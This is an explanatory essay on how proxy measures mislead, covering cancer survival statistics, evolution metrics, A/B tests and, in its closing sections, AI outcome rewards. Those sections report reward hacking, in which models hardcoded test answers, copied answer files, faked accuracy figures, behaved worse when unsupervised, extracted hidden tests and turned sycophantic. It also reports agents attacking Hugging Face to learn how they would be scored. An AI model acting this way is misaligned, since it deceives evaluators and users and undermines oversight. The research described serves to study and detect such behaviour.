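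$$r_t^{\text{bonus}} = e_{\text{now}} - e_{\text{final}}$$

For the random screen, both terms are 1, so the bonus is 0. The older bonus, plain prediction error, assumes that $e_{\text{final}}$ is always zero, as if a good enough model could predict anything. On this view, a false assumption about what would otherwise happen produces the television's reward, just as it produces carbon credits when a threat is overestimated.

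Nobody can observe $e_{\text{final}}$ during training, so Bhaskara and Wang train a second network to estimate it from the errors that remain after each update. They expect this to be easier than predicting the observations, because the second network only has to learn how hard something is to predict. In a small grid world that mixed learnable and random events, the method produced more accurate models than bonuses for prediction error alone or for rarely visited places. The estimate also includes error caused by the limits of the agent's model, so an agent with a small model will tend to ignore things that a larger model could learn.

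Hou and colleagues measured the benefits and drawbacks of such a bonus. Their version rewards the agent for how much the model improves from one update to the next. They tested it in a simulated task of driving a car in a valley and counted how many of 100 combinations of position and speed the agent reached. In a noisy version of the task, the agent could also take an action that froze the car and gave the agent random observations.

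| Bonus | Coverage without noise | Coverage with noise |
|---|---|---|
| Improvement in prediction | 76.5% | 67.0% |
| Disagreement among several models | 91.2% | 61.0% |
| Prediction error on features the agent can affect | 90.9% | 12.8% |

Prediction error worked very well until the agent had a television to switch on, when its result fell from 90.9% to 12.8%. Rewarding improvement protected against the noise but led to less exploration when there was none, so a designer who knows that the environment is predictable might reasonably prefer another method. Hou and colleagues ran each method only five times, and the results varied a lot between runs. This makes the small lead of rewarding improvement over disagreement among models in the noisy version uncertain, but it doesn't cast doubt on the much larger fall for prediction error.

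Even improvement can be poor evidence of learning. In another example from Viteri and colleagues, a machine has two buttons. One reveals an unknown fact about the machine, as a 0 or a 1, and the other shows the result of a single coin toss. Whichever digit appears first then repeats for ever. Suppose the fact is equally likely to be a 0 or a 1, and the agent's bonus depends on how much better it becomes at compressing its history. The two buttons may earn different amounts, but if the bonus is fixed without knowledge of the wiring, swapping which button reveals the fact doesn't change the average bonus for any way of pressing them, because both digits remain equally likely. An agent that presses the buttons in the way that earns the most on average will therefore still do so when its first press shows the coin toss, and it will never learn the fact.

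## Does it help to ask how long an effect lasts?

A judge who distrusts large effects can count only lasting ones. The village charity already does this in part, because it scores each repair by how long the quiet lasts as well as by how much complaints fall.

One reason to ask how long an effect lasts is that chance matters less over a longer period. Suppose a sound pump draws an average of 4 complaints a month and an unsound one draws 5, and that the monthly counts vary normally around these averages with a standard deviation of 2. If the charity compares the pumps over one month, the sound one will look worse about 36% of the time. This falls to 11% over a year and 2% over three years.

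Faking an effect for longer also tends to cost more. Suppose the clerk charges a crew 10 dollars a month to lose calls, and a careful repair costs the crew 60 dollars more than a careless one. If the bonus requires only a quiet quarter, bribing the clerk is cheaper than repairing carefully, because three months of bribes cost 30 dollars. A year of bribes costs 120 dollars, so a bonus that requires a quiet year makes the careful repair cheaper.

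Both arguments have limits. Averaging removes only errors that vary from month to month, so it doesn't correct for a phone line that stays broken for three years. And a longer-lasting fake takes more effort only if somebody has to keep it up, while a crew chief who cuts the phone wire has to do it only once.

### Starting the clock earlier

Persistence is the time between a beginning and an end, so it can increase because the beginning has moved earlier. The best-studied example is the five-year survival rate for cancer, which is the share of patients still alive five years after diagnosis. Many people read a rising rate as a sign that medicine is saving lives.

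In a 2007 campaign advertisement, the former New York mayor Rudy Giuliani said that his chance of surviving prostate cancer had been 82% in the United States and would have been only 44% in England. Scientific American's *Knowing Your Chances* explains why the comparison misled people. American doctors found most prostate cancers by screening healthy men with a blood test, which British doctors did not routinely use. Yet about 26 in every 100,000 American men died of the disease, against 27 in Britain.

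Suppose a group of men are diagnosed with cancer at 67, when they develop symptoms, and all die at 70. Their five-year survival rate is 0%. If screening had found the same cancers at 60 and the men had still died at 70, the rate would have been 100%, even though nobody would have lived longer. The years by which screening advances the diagnosis are called the lead time, and counting them as extra life is called lead-time bias.

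The bias remains even when treatment helps. If early treatment had kept the men alive until 71, their survival after diagnosis would have risen from 3 years to 11, but only one of the 8 added years would have been extra life.

Screening also changes who counts as a patient. Some tumours meet the definition of cancer but would never cause symptoms in the patient's lifetime, and finding them is called overdiagnosis. Suppose that 1,000 men have progressive cancer and 440 of them are alive after five years, a survival rate of 44%. Screening then finds another 2,000 men with harmless tumours, none of whom die of cancer in that time. The rate becomes

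$$\frac{440 + 2{,}000}{1{,}000 + 2{,}000} \approx 81\%$$

although the same 560 men have died.

Two harmless tumours for every dangerous one is an extreme assumption. The National Cancer Institute's *Crunching Numbers* reports estimates that 20% to 50% of the prostate cancers found by screening are overdiagnosed. With those shares, the survival rate in the example would still rise from 44% to between 55% and 72%, even though no lives were saved.

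The institute also describes a related problem, length bias. Slow-growing tumours spend longer in the stage when a test can detect them but the patient has no symptoms. A tumour that stays in this stage for four years is four times as likely to be detectable on the day of a single scan as one that stays for a year. Screening therefore tends to find the cancers that would have taken longest to kill the patient anyway.

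A pump crew could similarly "repair" pumps that had nothing wrong with them, which would add many long quiet periods to its record without making any village's water safer.

### Do longer survival times mean fewer deaths?

Welch, Schwartz and Woloshin (2000), in *Are increasing 5-year survival rates evidence of success against cancer?*, studied the 20 most common types of solid tumour in the United States between 1950 and 1995. Five-year survival had risen for all 20, by between 3 and 50 percentage points. Mortality, the rate of deaths from a cancer in the whole population, had fallen for 12 types and risen for 8. The change in survival had a correlation of 0.00 with the change in mortality and +0.49 with the change in incidence, the rate of new diagnoses. Welch and colleagues concluded that changes in survival mainly reflected changes in diagnosis.

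Mortality depends on how many people get a cancer as well as on how well doctors treat it, so a rise in mortality is not decisive evidence that treatment failed to improve. *On the Validity of Using Increases in 5-Year Survival Rates* (Maruvka, Tang and Michor, 2014) gives the example of non-Hodgkin lymphoma in the United States. Between 1975 and 2000, incidence rose from 11 to 20 per 100,000 people and mortality from 5.6 to 7.9. If treatment had stayed the same, mortality should have risen in proportion to incidence, to 10.2. This suggests that at least part of the increase in five-year survival, from 47% to 70%, was real.

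Maruvka and colleagues therefore divided mortality by incidence and compared changes in this ratio with changes in survival. In the American data, the correlation was −0.55, so cancers with larger gains in survival tended to have larger falls in deaths per diagnosis. Groups of patients in four Nordic countries showed the same pattern. Lichtenberg's *Are Increasing 5-Year Survival Rates Evidence of Success Against Cancer?* is a reexamination with the same title as the 2000 paper. It also found a highly significant correlation between survival and mortality in American and Australian data after controlling for growth in incidence.

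Overdiagnosis can produce this correlation too. In the example with 560 deaths, adding 2,000 harmless tumours lowers deaths per diagnosis from 0.56 to 0.19 and raises survival to 81%. For this reason, Maruvka and colleagues repeated their analysis with only those cancers whose incidence had not increased, and the correlation mostly held. This makes it harder to attribute the whole correlation to overdiagnosis, but overdiagnosis could still contribute. If fewer people smoke while scanners find more harmless lung tumours, the number of diagnoses can stay level.

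Rising survival rates probably reflect both better treatment and earlier or unnecessary diagnosis, in proportions that differ between cancers. The rates are therefore weak evidence about screening in particular, since screening directly changes who is diagnosed and when. Welch and colleagues still considered five-year survival a valid way to compare treatments within a randomized trial, where doctors assign patients by chance after diagnosis, so neither group tends to be diagnosed earlier. To find out whether a screening test saves lives, researchers have to assign healthy people to screening or usual care and count the cancer deaths in each group.

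Many doctors do not distinguish higher survival rates from evidence of lives saved. In *Do Physicians Understand Cancer Screening Statistics?*, Wegwarth, Schwartz and colleagues (2012) described two hypothetical screening tests to 412 American primary care physicians. One raised five-year survival from 68% to 99%, and the other lowered cancer deaths from 2 to 1.6 in 1,000 people. Only the second result was evidence that a test saved lives, but 69% of the physicians said they would definitely recommend the first test, compared with 23% for the second. Their answers about hypothetical tests may not match what they do in practice.

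The misunderstanding matters more once a health service adopts survival as a target. In 2019, the British government set the National Health Service (NHS) the goal that, by 2028, 55,000 more people a year should survive cancer for at least five years after diagnosis. Oke, Brown and colleagues (2023), in *Deceptive measures of progress in the NHS long-term plan for cancer*, point out that South Korea came close to such a number by accident. After clinics there began offering ultrasound screening of the thyroid, diagnoses of thyroid cancer increased 15-fold over a decade, and all of the increase was in small tumours of a type that very rarely kills. In 2011, more than 40,000 people received the diagnosis, virtually all of whom survive for at least five years. A website for medical tourists advertised South Korea's thyroid cancer survival rate as the highest in the world. Oke and colleagues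 found no evidence that anyone had benefited, and many people had unneeded surgery.

They propose that the NHS count cancer deaths, and cancers first found at a late stage, per head of population. Finding more tumours doesn't increase the population that these counts are divided by. But the number of late-stage diagnoses is only an indirect measure of what patients want. In a British trial, ovarian cancer screening reduced the number of women first diagnosed at the most advanced stage by 25%, but it did not reduce deaths from the disease.

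### Lasting because nothing removes it

An effect may last for reasons unrelated to quality, even when the judge has timed it correctly. If a crew damages a well beyond repair, villagers will walk to a stream instead and eventually stop phoning about the pump. The lack of complaints lasts because the damage is hard to undo, and some AI designers penalize effects for that reason.

Biologists face a version of this problem when they ask whether a trait is useful. Natural selection tends to preserve useful traits, so a trait that spreads and stays may well be an adaptation. Researchers in artificial life, who study software populations that reproduce, mutate and compete, have based measurements on this idea. They hope to achieve the continuing production of new forms that *An Overview of Open-Ended Evolution* (2019) describes as nature's creative productivity. To tell whether they have succeeded,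 they need to separate useful novelty from random change.

Mark Bedau and Norman Packard introduced evolutionary activity statistics for this purpose in the 1990s. The statistics give each component of a system, such as a gene or a species, a counter that rises for as long as the component exists. In the version described in *An Ecolab Perspective on the Bedau Evolutionary Statistics*, a species' counter rises at every step by the size of its population.

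Persistence alone would be poor evidence of usefulness. In a population of 100 whose members reproduce and die at random, everyone will eventually descend from a single member, and that member's useless genes will have lasted along with the rest. Researchers therefore run a "neutral shadow", a copy of the model in which they have turned natural selection off. They subtract the activity that arises in the shadow from the activity in the original:

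$$A_i = \sum_t \left[\,n_i(t) - m(t)\,\right]$$

Here $n_i(t)$ is the population of species $i$ at step $t$, and $m(t)$ is the population expected from the shadow. A species with 20 members for 50 steps has a raw activity of 1,000. If species in the shadow average 6 members over the same period, luck can explain 300 of this, and the remaining 700 is a sign of adaptation.

Mean cumulative activity averages this quantity over all species. A second statistic, new activity, measures how much activity comes from recent arrivals, so that a system permanently dominated by one successful species does not look inventive. Bedau used these statistics to sort systems into four classes, the fourth distinguished by continuing growth in adaptive activity. According to the Ecolab paper, none of the artificial systems he had tested, including the well-known Echo and Tierra, reached the fourth class.

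The MODES toolbox, which Dolson and colleagues published in 2019, deals with short-lived novelty more directly. A population that mutates constantly always contains many new variants, but most soon die out, so simply counting them would overstate the population's creativity. MODES applies a persistence filter, which keeps only those members of an earlier population that still have descendants a set number of generations later. It then measures novelty, complexity and diversity among them. *Exploring Flow-Lenia Universes with a Curiosity-driven AI Scientist* (2025) lists MODES among the more comprehensive measures now available, and notes that most artificial evolutionary systems still reach a plateau in complexity.

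The filter and the shadow remove different kinds of false evidence, but a useless gene can pass both if it sits next to a useful one. Offspring inherit the two together, so the useless gene has more descendants than it would by chance. Biologists call this hitchhiking. The counters correctly record the useless gene's activity as a product of selection, even though selection favoured its neighbour.

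A component can also last simply because it is durable. *Evolutionary Systems Thinking* (2026) reports a simulation in which patterns form at random from basic elements and disappear when their lifetimes end. In one condition, more stable patterns had longer lifetimes, while in the control all patterns had the same lifetime. A smaller set of long-lived patterns came to dominate in the first condition, even though the simulation had no measure of fitness.

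A simpler calculation, which leaves out the simulation's feedback from common patterns to new ones, shows how strong this can be. If two patterns each form 10 times per step, and one lasts for 1 step and the other for 50, there will soon be about 10 copies of the first and 500 of the second. Although the second pattern does nothing except last, it makes up 98% of the total.

If a researcher used the equal-lifetime condition as a shadow, the durable patterns would show far more activity than the shadow, and the test would count them as adaptive. One could accept that classification, since *Evolutionary Systems Thinking* regards differences in persistence as a form of selection. But "adaptive" would then mean little more than "good at lasting", and the test would give no evidence of any further property. The paper states that the result does not by itself demonstrate open-ended evolution.

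Similar doubts apply to systems that would reach the top class. Bedau speculated that the global economy and internet traffic belong there, partly because both have grown strongly for a long time. But internet traffic can grow because people connect more homes and watch more video, and it's not obvious that this resembles what evolution does to organisms. *Characterizing Open-Ended Evolution Through Undecidability Mechanisms in Random Boolean Networks* (2025) adds that researchers have not agreed on a definition of open-ended evolution, and that classifying a system as open-ended does not explain how it became so.

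### Predicting what will last

A judge who wants to measure lasting effects has to wait for them. A drug regulator may not want to wait ten years to see whether patients live longer, and a video service that tests thousands of changes a year can't give each one a year-long trial. In practice, judges predict the later outcome from early signs. The early sign is then a proxy for the lasting effect, which may itself be a proxy for something else.

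The standard method for combining early signs is the surrogate index, which Susan Athey and colleagues developed. Let $S$ be the early results, $X$ what the judge knows about people beforehand, and $Y$ the long-term outcome. The judge first uses historical data to estimate

$$\mu(S, X) = \mathbb{E}[\,Y \mid S, X\,]$$

and then runs a short experiment, calculates $\mu$ for each person in it, and compares the averages of the treated and untreated groups. For example, a streaming service may find in its records that each extra hour of viewing in the first week goes with a 2-point higher chance of still subscribing six months later. If a new way of ranking videos adds half an hour, the index predicts a gain of 1 percentage point.

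*The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) sets out three assumptions behind this. The treated and untreated groups must be comparable, as random assignment ensures. Once $S$ and $X$ are known, knowing who received the treatment must not help predict $Y$. And the historical relationship between early results and outcome must still hold in the new experiment.

*Long-Term Causal Inference with Imperfect Surrogates using Many Weak Experiments* (2023) shows that the second assumption can fail even when the treatment works entirely through the early results, so measuring more of them is not enough to satisfy it. People with more free time watch more videos and are also more likely to keep their subscriptions. Part of the 2-point difference in the streaming service's records therefore comes from free time, which a new ranking does not increase, so the index will overestimate the long-term benefit.

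The index can even predict a gain when the outcome gets worse, which statisticians call the surrogate paradox. Suppose that 80% of subscribers will stay whatever happens, while 20% are thinking of leaving. The new ranking adds an hour of viewing for each loyal subscriber and takes away half an hour from each of the others, who become 5 points less likely to stay. Average viewing rises by 0.7 hours, so the index predicts that retention will rise by 1.4 points, but it actually falls by 1 point.

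An early sign can also make a useful treatment look useless, but *Resilience Measures for the Surrogate Paradox* (2025) describes the paradox as the most unacceptable risk in medicine, because doctors would be giving patients something harmful in the belief that it helps. Early signs are often right, though. *A Functional-Class Meta-Analytic Framework for Quantifying Surrogate Resilience* (2026) describes an early drug approval that long-term studies later supported, finding that patients who took the drug lived longer. If the regulator had waited for those studies, some patients would have died before they could get it.

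### How often do early results mislead online platforms?

Online platforms can compare early and late results more easily than regulators can, because they run many A/B tests, experiments that randomly assign users to two versions of a service. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop where 26 experts from 15 platforms and 4 universities discussed how well short tests predict long-term results.

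Most participants thought that reversals, where the short-run and long-run effects have opposite signs, were rare. Microsoft had reported that it could not find an experiment in which a statistically significant result later became significant in the other direction. In 95% of 200 tests at Netflix, the decision to launch a change would have been the same after two weeks as after two months.

*PROXIMA* (Amudala, 2026) cites a second figure from the same Netflix work, a precision of 79%. This means that the later data would not have supported about a fifth of the launches chosen from the early data. The two sets of decisions can still agree 95% of the time if most changes have no clear effect. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 changes would be launched based on the early data, and that the later data don't support 21 of them. If the later data also support 29 changes that the early data did not, the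 decisions differ on 50 changes and agree on the other 950.

Amudala's own test shows that high agreement can mean little. In 80 simulated experiments built from public data, decisions based on early signs matched those based on the long-term outcome 98.4% of the time, averaged over two datasets. But launching was the better choice based on the long-term outcome in 79 of the 80 experiments, so a rule that launched everything without looking at any data would have had the same score.

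Reversals are more common in some areas than in others. Workshop participants mentioned pricing and aggressive attempts to make money from players of online games, and changes that affect the quality of what users see. Sigerson and colleagues collected several published examples involving quality.

| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook removed some quality measures, including those against clickbait, for a random group of users | After a month, activity was higher by most measures, with about 0.4% more items shown | After two years, overall activity was lower |
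| YouTube lowered the ranking of "trashy" or tabloid-style videos | After three weeks, watch time was down 0.5% | After three months, watch time was up |
| Facebook sent users only the notifications that seemed relevant | Time spent fell at first | After a year, time spent was up |

This pattern matters for any judge who treats engagement as evidence of quality. Early engagement may predict later engagement well for most changes, such as a new button or layout, but mislead when a change lowers content quality. High average accuracy across all experiments would not reveal this problem.

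Using an early sign of persistence as a target can also make it useless for prediction. One participant described a platform whose past experiments show that activity on day 7 predicts activity on day 60. The platform then starts sending users a notification every 7 days. This raises activity on day 7 for a reason that was absent from the earlier experiments, so the old relationship can't be used to predict activity on day 60. This is the causal variant of Goodhart's law.

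Learning the relationship from experiments instead of ordinary records avoids the problem of free time, but creates another. If chance puts slightly keener users in the treated group, both their early and their late activity will be higher, even if the change did nothing. Across many experiments with small effects, these chance differences produce a strong correlation between the measured early and late effects. Sigerson and colleagues suggest that a platform can see this by reshuffling its users at random, which removes any real effects but leaves the correlation.

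One remedy is to split each experiment's users into two random halves, then measure the early effect in one half and the late effect in the other. A chance excess of keen users in the first half then does not affect the late measurement, while a real effect appears in both halves.

Despite these difficulties, participants did not generally favour complicated indices. The short-run effect on the quantity the platform cares about in the long run was often hard to improve on, and staff trusted it more because they could see why it had moved. Participants also agreed that nothing replaces a well-run long experiment, and that even a few such experiments can show whether an index works.

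The claim that reversals are rare rests mainly on industry experience. Sigerson and colleagues acknowledge that systematic public evidence is scarce and the available long experiments are not a representative sample. Teams usually stop an experiment early when its effect is very large in either direction. Changes that look bad at first seldom run long enough for anyone to learn whether they would have turned out well, as YouTube's did.

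Most of this evidence also concerns long-term business results, such as how many people still use a service. Those results may be the platform's goal, but they are another proxy for whether the service is good for its users. A subscriber who stays because cancelling is difficult counts as much toward retention as one who enjoys the service.

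## What do AI systems learn when they are rewarded for results?

A developer who wants an AI system to write sound software has much the same problem as the village charity. Judging whether a program is sound takes an expert's time, so developers often run tests on it and reward the system if the tests pass. This is an outcome reward, a training signal that depends on the result of a system's actions and not on how the system reached it.

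### Training on test results

Training usually starts from a language model that can already write code. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the reinforcement learning that follows. The developer gives the model a prompt, rates the responses it writes, and updates it to make higher-rated responses more likely and lower-rated ones less likely. For a coding agent, the prompt is a programming problem, and the rating might be 1 if the program passes every test and 0 otherwise.

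In a common method called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the model attempts the same problem several times, and the training algorithm compares the attempts. If attempt $i$ earns the reward $r_i$, its advantage is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma_r}$$

where $\bar{r}$ and $\sigma_r$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. The algorithm makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely.

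Suppose the problem is to write a program that counts the working days between two dates, and the two tests expect the answers 5 and 23. Six of eight attempts fail. One passes because it handles weekends and holidays correctly. The other passes because it stores the two pairs of dates used in the tests and returns 5 for the first pair and 23 for the second. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each failing program has an advantage of −0.58 and both passing programs have an advantage of 1.73, which means training reinforces the program with stored answers as strongly as the correct one.

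The algorithm cannot distinguish the two because its only information about them is that both earned 1. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* describes such a reward as a compression that gives many different behaviours the same score, so a valid proof and a fabricated argument may count as equal. The problem is a property gap, since the program with the list did pass the tests and nobody recorded anything wrongly.

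Faulty tests make the problem worse. If the second test wrongly expects 24, the correct program fails, and training may reinforce only an attempt that uses a list of expected answers. If all eight attempts use such lists, they all earn 1, so comparing each with the average leads to no change.

Gaming can also spread faster than honest work, even though each success counts the same, because the habit of listing expected answers works on every problem whose tests the system can see or guess, while a correct program solves only one. To illustrate this roughly, suppose that a system games the tests in 1% of its attempts and always passes when it does, while its honest attempts pass 30% of the time. If each round of training multiplies the share of each approach in proportion to its pass rate, the system will be gaming 55% of the time after four rounds and 93% after six. If honest attempts pass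 90% of the time, the figure after six rounds is still below 2%. Real training is messier, but this is a reason to expect more gaming on harder tasks.

### Benchmarks that can catch gaming

When a model games a test successfully, the result looks the same as an honest pass, so researchers who want to count such cases need tasks in which they can detect them. One approach is to make an honest pass impossible. In *ImpossibleBench* (2025), by Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, the tests contradict the task, so any program that passes must have gamed them. This shows whether a model will cheat when it has no other way to pass, but is weaker evidence of what it does when an honest solution exists.

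*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) studied the second situation. Thirteen models worked as agents on multi-step jobs such as searching server logs and speeding up programs. A grader outside the agent's workspace recomputed the correct results, and Thaman used fixed rules to search the agent's log for six kinds of exploit. The instructions didn't mention cheating or monitoring.

OpenAI's o3 had to find certain records in a large log, which takes about eight steps. It listed the files in its folder, found one that contained the answers, and copied them in two steps. DeepSeek-R1-Zero had to train and evaluate a prediction model. It read the script that would check its submission and saw that the script never loaded the model. It then submitted an empty model file with plausible accuracy figures it had invented. Both agents skipped the work, although o3's answers were correct.

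Exploit rates ranged from 0% for two Claude models to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. DeepSeek-V3, which shares R1-Zero's architecture and initial training, had a rate of 0.6%. After that initial training, developers trained R1-Zero by reinforcement learning and V3 mainly on examples to imitate. The difference in rates suggests that reinforcement learning encourages gaming, but as Thaman acknowledges, the two models differ in everything about their later training. The small rates are also imprecise, because the stated design gives only about 275 separately scored results per model. V3's rate represents one or two exploits, compared with about 38 for R1-Zero.

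The AI systems cheated more on harder jobs, as the rough model predicts. Thaman made harder versions of the jobs, with more data and tighter limits, but left the opportunities for cheating unchanged. The median number of steps in an honest solution rose from 12 to 23, and exploit rates rose for all 13 models. The rate for o3 rose from 11.8% to 19.6%. Claude Opus 4.5's rise from 0% to 1.2% could be chance, but a rise in all 13 models is unlikely to be.

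When Thaman removed the answer files and tightened the checks, the average exploit rate fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, while the share of jobs done correctly hardly changed (83.2% before, 82.8% after). The agents therefore seem to have cheated mostly on jobs they could have done without cheating.

In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) gave models text games such as Wordle, along with a simulated file system in which they had hidden exploits. Because they knew where each exploit was, a program could detect its use without a human or another AI model having to interpret what the model had done. They tested 12 models on 21 games and counted a three-game session as hacked if the model used an exploit in any of the games.

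| Planted opportunity | Average share of sessions gamed | Range across models |
|---|---|---|
| A file containing the solution | 12.7% | 0% to 56.3% |
| A bug in the game's code | 34.8% | 8% to 50% |
| A file revealing the opponent's instructions | 17.5% | 0% to 60% |
| A file that changes what the opponent reads | 3.8% | 0% to 31.4% |

The average over all four was 17.2%. Some of this may not deserve to be called gaming. The program flagged a model for opening the solution file even if it didn't use the solution, and a player given a file system might reasonably look around in it. Roth and colleagues tested this partly by varying the instructions in three of the games. Gaming became less common when they told five models to follow the rules, and less common still when they forbade exploits outright. Some gaming remained even then, and misunderstanding can't easily explain it.

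Telling models that they would be replaced if they lost made little difference to how much they gamed the task, and the Claude and Gemini models did so less under that pressure. Memory of earlier games had a larger effect. Three models that played ten games of Wordle in a row with this memory often needed several games to find the hidden solution, but then almost always used it again.

### Watching a model before and after training

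Thaman's study and the one by Roth and colleagues tested finished models, so their results can't show what the models learned from outcome rewards. Çağatan and Zhao (2026) did the training themselves in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, using text versions of the AI Safety Gridworlds, very small simulated worlds that DeepMind researchers published in 2017. In some of these worlds, the agent receives an observed reward, while a hidden reward measures how well it did what the designer wanted.

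In Boat Race, the agent is meant to go round a track and earns points for crossing arrow tiles in the right direction. It can also earn points by stepping on and off a single arrow, much like the agent that circled in CoastRunners. Çağatan and Zhao trained models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, which scored close to the minimum before training. After training, the two largest had an observed reward of about 22 but a hidden reward near 0. Completing laps would have earned about 50.

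Completing laps would also have earned about 50 in *observed* reward, so the models had settled on a poor strategy even by the measure they were trained on. They found the back-and-forth trick almost at once, and training reinforced it before they had tried a full lap. In the pump example, small improvements led to the best available score because the payoff had a single peak, but Boat Race also has a lower peak close to where the models start.

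In a second world, the agent can take a shortcut across a penalized tile. The observed reward deducts points for this only when a supervisor is present, while the hidden reward always deducts them. The 14-billion-parameter model learned to take the shortcut when the supervisor was absent, and reached about 40 in observed reward and 25 in hidden reward. The gap of about 15 comes from gaming, but 25 is still far higher than the model's score before training, so an outcome reward can teach useful skills and gaming at the same time.

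Training also succeeded in a world that tests whether an agent can cope with a changed layout. It mostly failed in a world set on an island, although the observed and hidden rewards were identical there. The agent lost a point for each step, so it scored better by walking into the water, which ended the attempt, than by wandering without finding the goal. Most of the trained models learned to head for the water, but one run of the largest model learned to reach the goal.

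Çağatan and Zhao tried to fix the failures in several ways, including prompts that encouraged exploration, a longer memory of past moves and a reward for varied output. The models still arrived at the same strategies, though sometimes a little later.

The prompts did not state the goal, so the models may have failed to recognize the task rather than gamed it. When Çağatan and Zhao told an untrained 235-billion-parameter model to complete laps in Boat Race, its hidden reward rose from −9 to 22, so not knowing the goal explains part of the failure. A related model designed for longer reasoning scored 48 without being told the goal.

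The hidden reward can mislead too. The reasoning model scored very well in a world that measures whether an agent resists being switched off, but its written reasoning showed that it had walked into the off switch because it mistook the switch for an object to collect. Even this measure, the closest to the designer's goal, was based only on what happened, so it also left out the agent's understanding.

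### Answers that never arrive

A reward can also teach a model to stop answering. In *Better Call Reward*, the study of legal questions discussed earlier in connection with overoptimization, accuracy declined early in training. The study rewarded a model for citing more sources, using more legal jargon and writing longer answers. None of these depends on whether the answer is right, so the reward differs from a test of results, but the study shows that qualities a score doesn't measure can decline.

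On 320 of the yes-or-no questions, the share of correct answers fell from 50% before training to 7.2% after it. The share of responses that contained an answer in the required form fell from 90% to 10.9%, which accounts for the whole drop. When the trained model answered in that form, it was right 65.7% of the time, compared with 55.6% before training, but it gave only about 35 such answers, so the improvement may be chance.

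There are two possible explanations. The model may have learned to avoid committing itself, since a bare "Answer: Yes" would have earned a reward of about −1.1 even when correct, while responses late in training averaged about 1.0. Alternatively, many responses may have been cut off before they reached the answer. The experiment limited responses to 256 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), the instructions put the answer at the end, and the reward kept rising with length beyond that limit. Average length grew from 136 tokens to about 250. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, but testing the trained model with a higher limit would.

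### Three values for one model

Gaming also affects measurements of what a model can do. A common measure is the 50% time horizon. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that this is how long a person would need for tasks that the AI agent completes half the time. It does not measure how long the agent itself can run.

In June 2026, METR (2026), a nonprofit research group that evaluates AI models, tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The model cheated more often than any public model that METR had tested with the same software. In some tasks it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests it would face, and in another it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. The result depended on how METR scored these attempts:

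| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | outside the reliable range |

The values differ so much because they depend on how the evaluator counts cheating. Suppose a model attempts ten very long tasks, solves three honestly, fails three and cheats on four. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if the evaluator leaves out those four tasks, and 70% if cheating counts as success. The tasks would therefore be beyond the model's time horizon, exactly at it, or within it, respectively.

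None of the three treatments shows how the model would have done if it hadn't cheated. Counting cheating as failure assumes that it would have failed every time. Leaving the attempts out assumes that the remaining tasks are typical, but the model may have cheated mainly on the tasks that were hardest to do honestly. There are also few long tasks. Only five of METR's 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*.

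METR does not consider any of the three values a robust measurement. It concluded from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that the model was not far ahead of its competitors. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, but METR writes that this requirement did not change its conclusions.

METR was somewhat reassured that the model misbehaved openly enough for OpenAI to notice and report the incidents. If a later model misbehaved much less, METR might worry more, because the model could have learned to avoid detection. A falling rate of detected cheating is therefore ambiguous, like a complaint log with few entries. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating attacked the company Hugging Face. METR reported in August that the attack seemed aimed mainly at finding out how the evaluation would score the agents.

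### Rewarding what users like

AI systems can also be rewarded for users' reactions. ChatGPT users can give a response a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down, which is an effect of the response that OpenAI can easily count. On 24 and 25 April 2025, the company released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, trained with these reactions as an additional reward signal. The updated model was noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April.

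OpenAI believes the problem arose because several changes, each of which had looked beneficial by itself, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users sometimes favour agreeable responses, so the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings probably amplified the shift. OpenAI called this an early assessment and did not publish an experiment that removed the changes one at a time, so outsiders can't tell how much the ratings contributed.

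Adding a useful signal, such as users' reactions, could lead a system to favor flattery if the signal is given too much weight. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the main signal gives a candid response 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' reactions give them 0.5 and 0.9. If reactions make up 20% of the total reward, the candid response scores higher, 0.74 to 0.66. At 40%, the flattering one scores higher, 0.72 to 0.68. The two tie when reactions make up a third of the total. A developer who adds a little feedback and sees no harm could therefore be close to the point where a little more reverses the result.

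OpenAI's checks before the release missed the problem. The update did well on the standard tests, but none of the tests used to approve a release measured sycophancy. OpenAI had also given the update to a small group of users and compared their reactions with those of other users. The group seemed to like it, but the comparison relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and on users' preferences, so it was likely to favour the behaviour that the new reward had encouraged. Some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reactions, a decision it later called wrong.

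In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". A thumbs-up records how a user feels when they read a response, and a person who enjoys hearing that quitting their job is a brilliant idea may feel differently a month later. Longer-term feedback might have caught some of these cases, but it might also have missed others, because people can keep returning to a source of flattery for years.

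### What a success score leaves out

An agent may do what the user asked and also make changes that the user didn't authorize. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) introduces SABench, a set of 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. Each task specifies the result the user wants and the changes the user has authorized. A program replays all the agent's changes and checks separately whether they achieved the result and whether they were authorized. For example, an agent that is asked to cancel one meeting in a weekly series, and cancels that meeting and then the whole series, has reached the goal but caused an unauthorized side effect.

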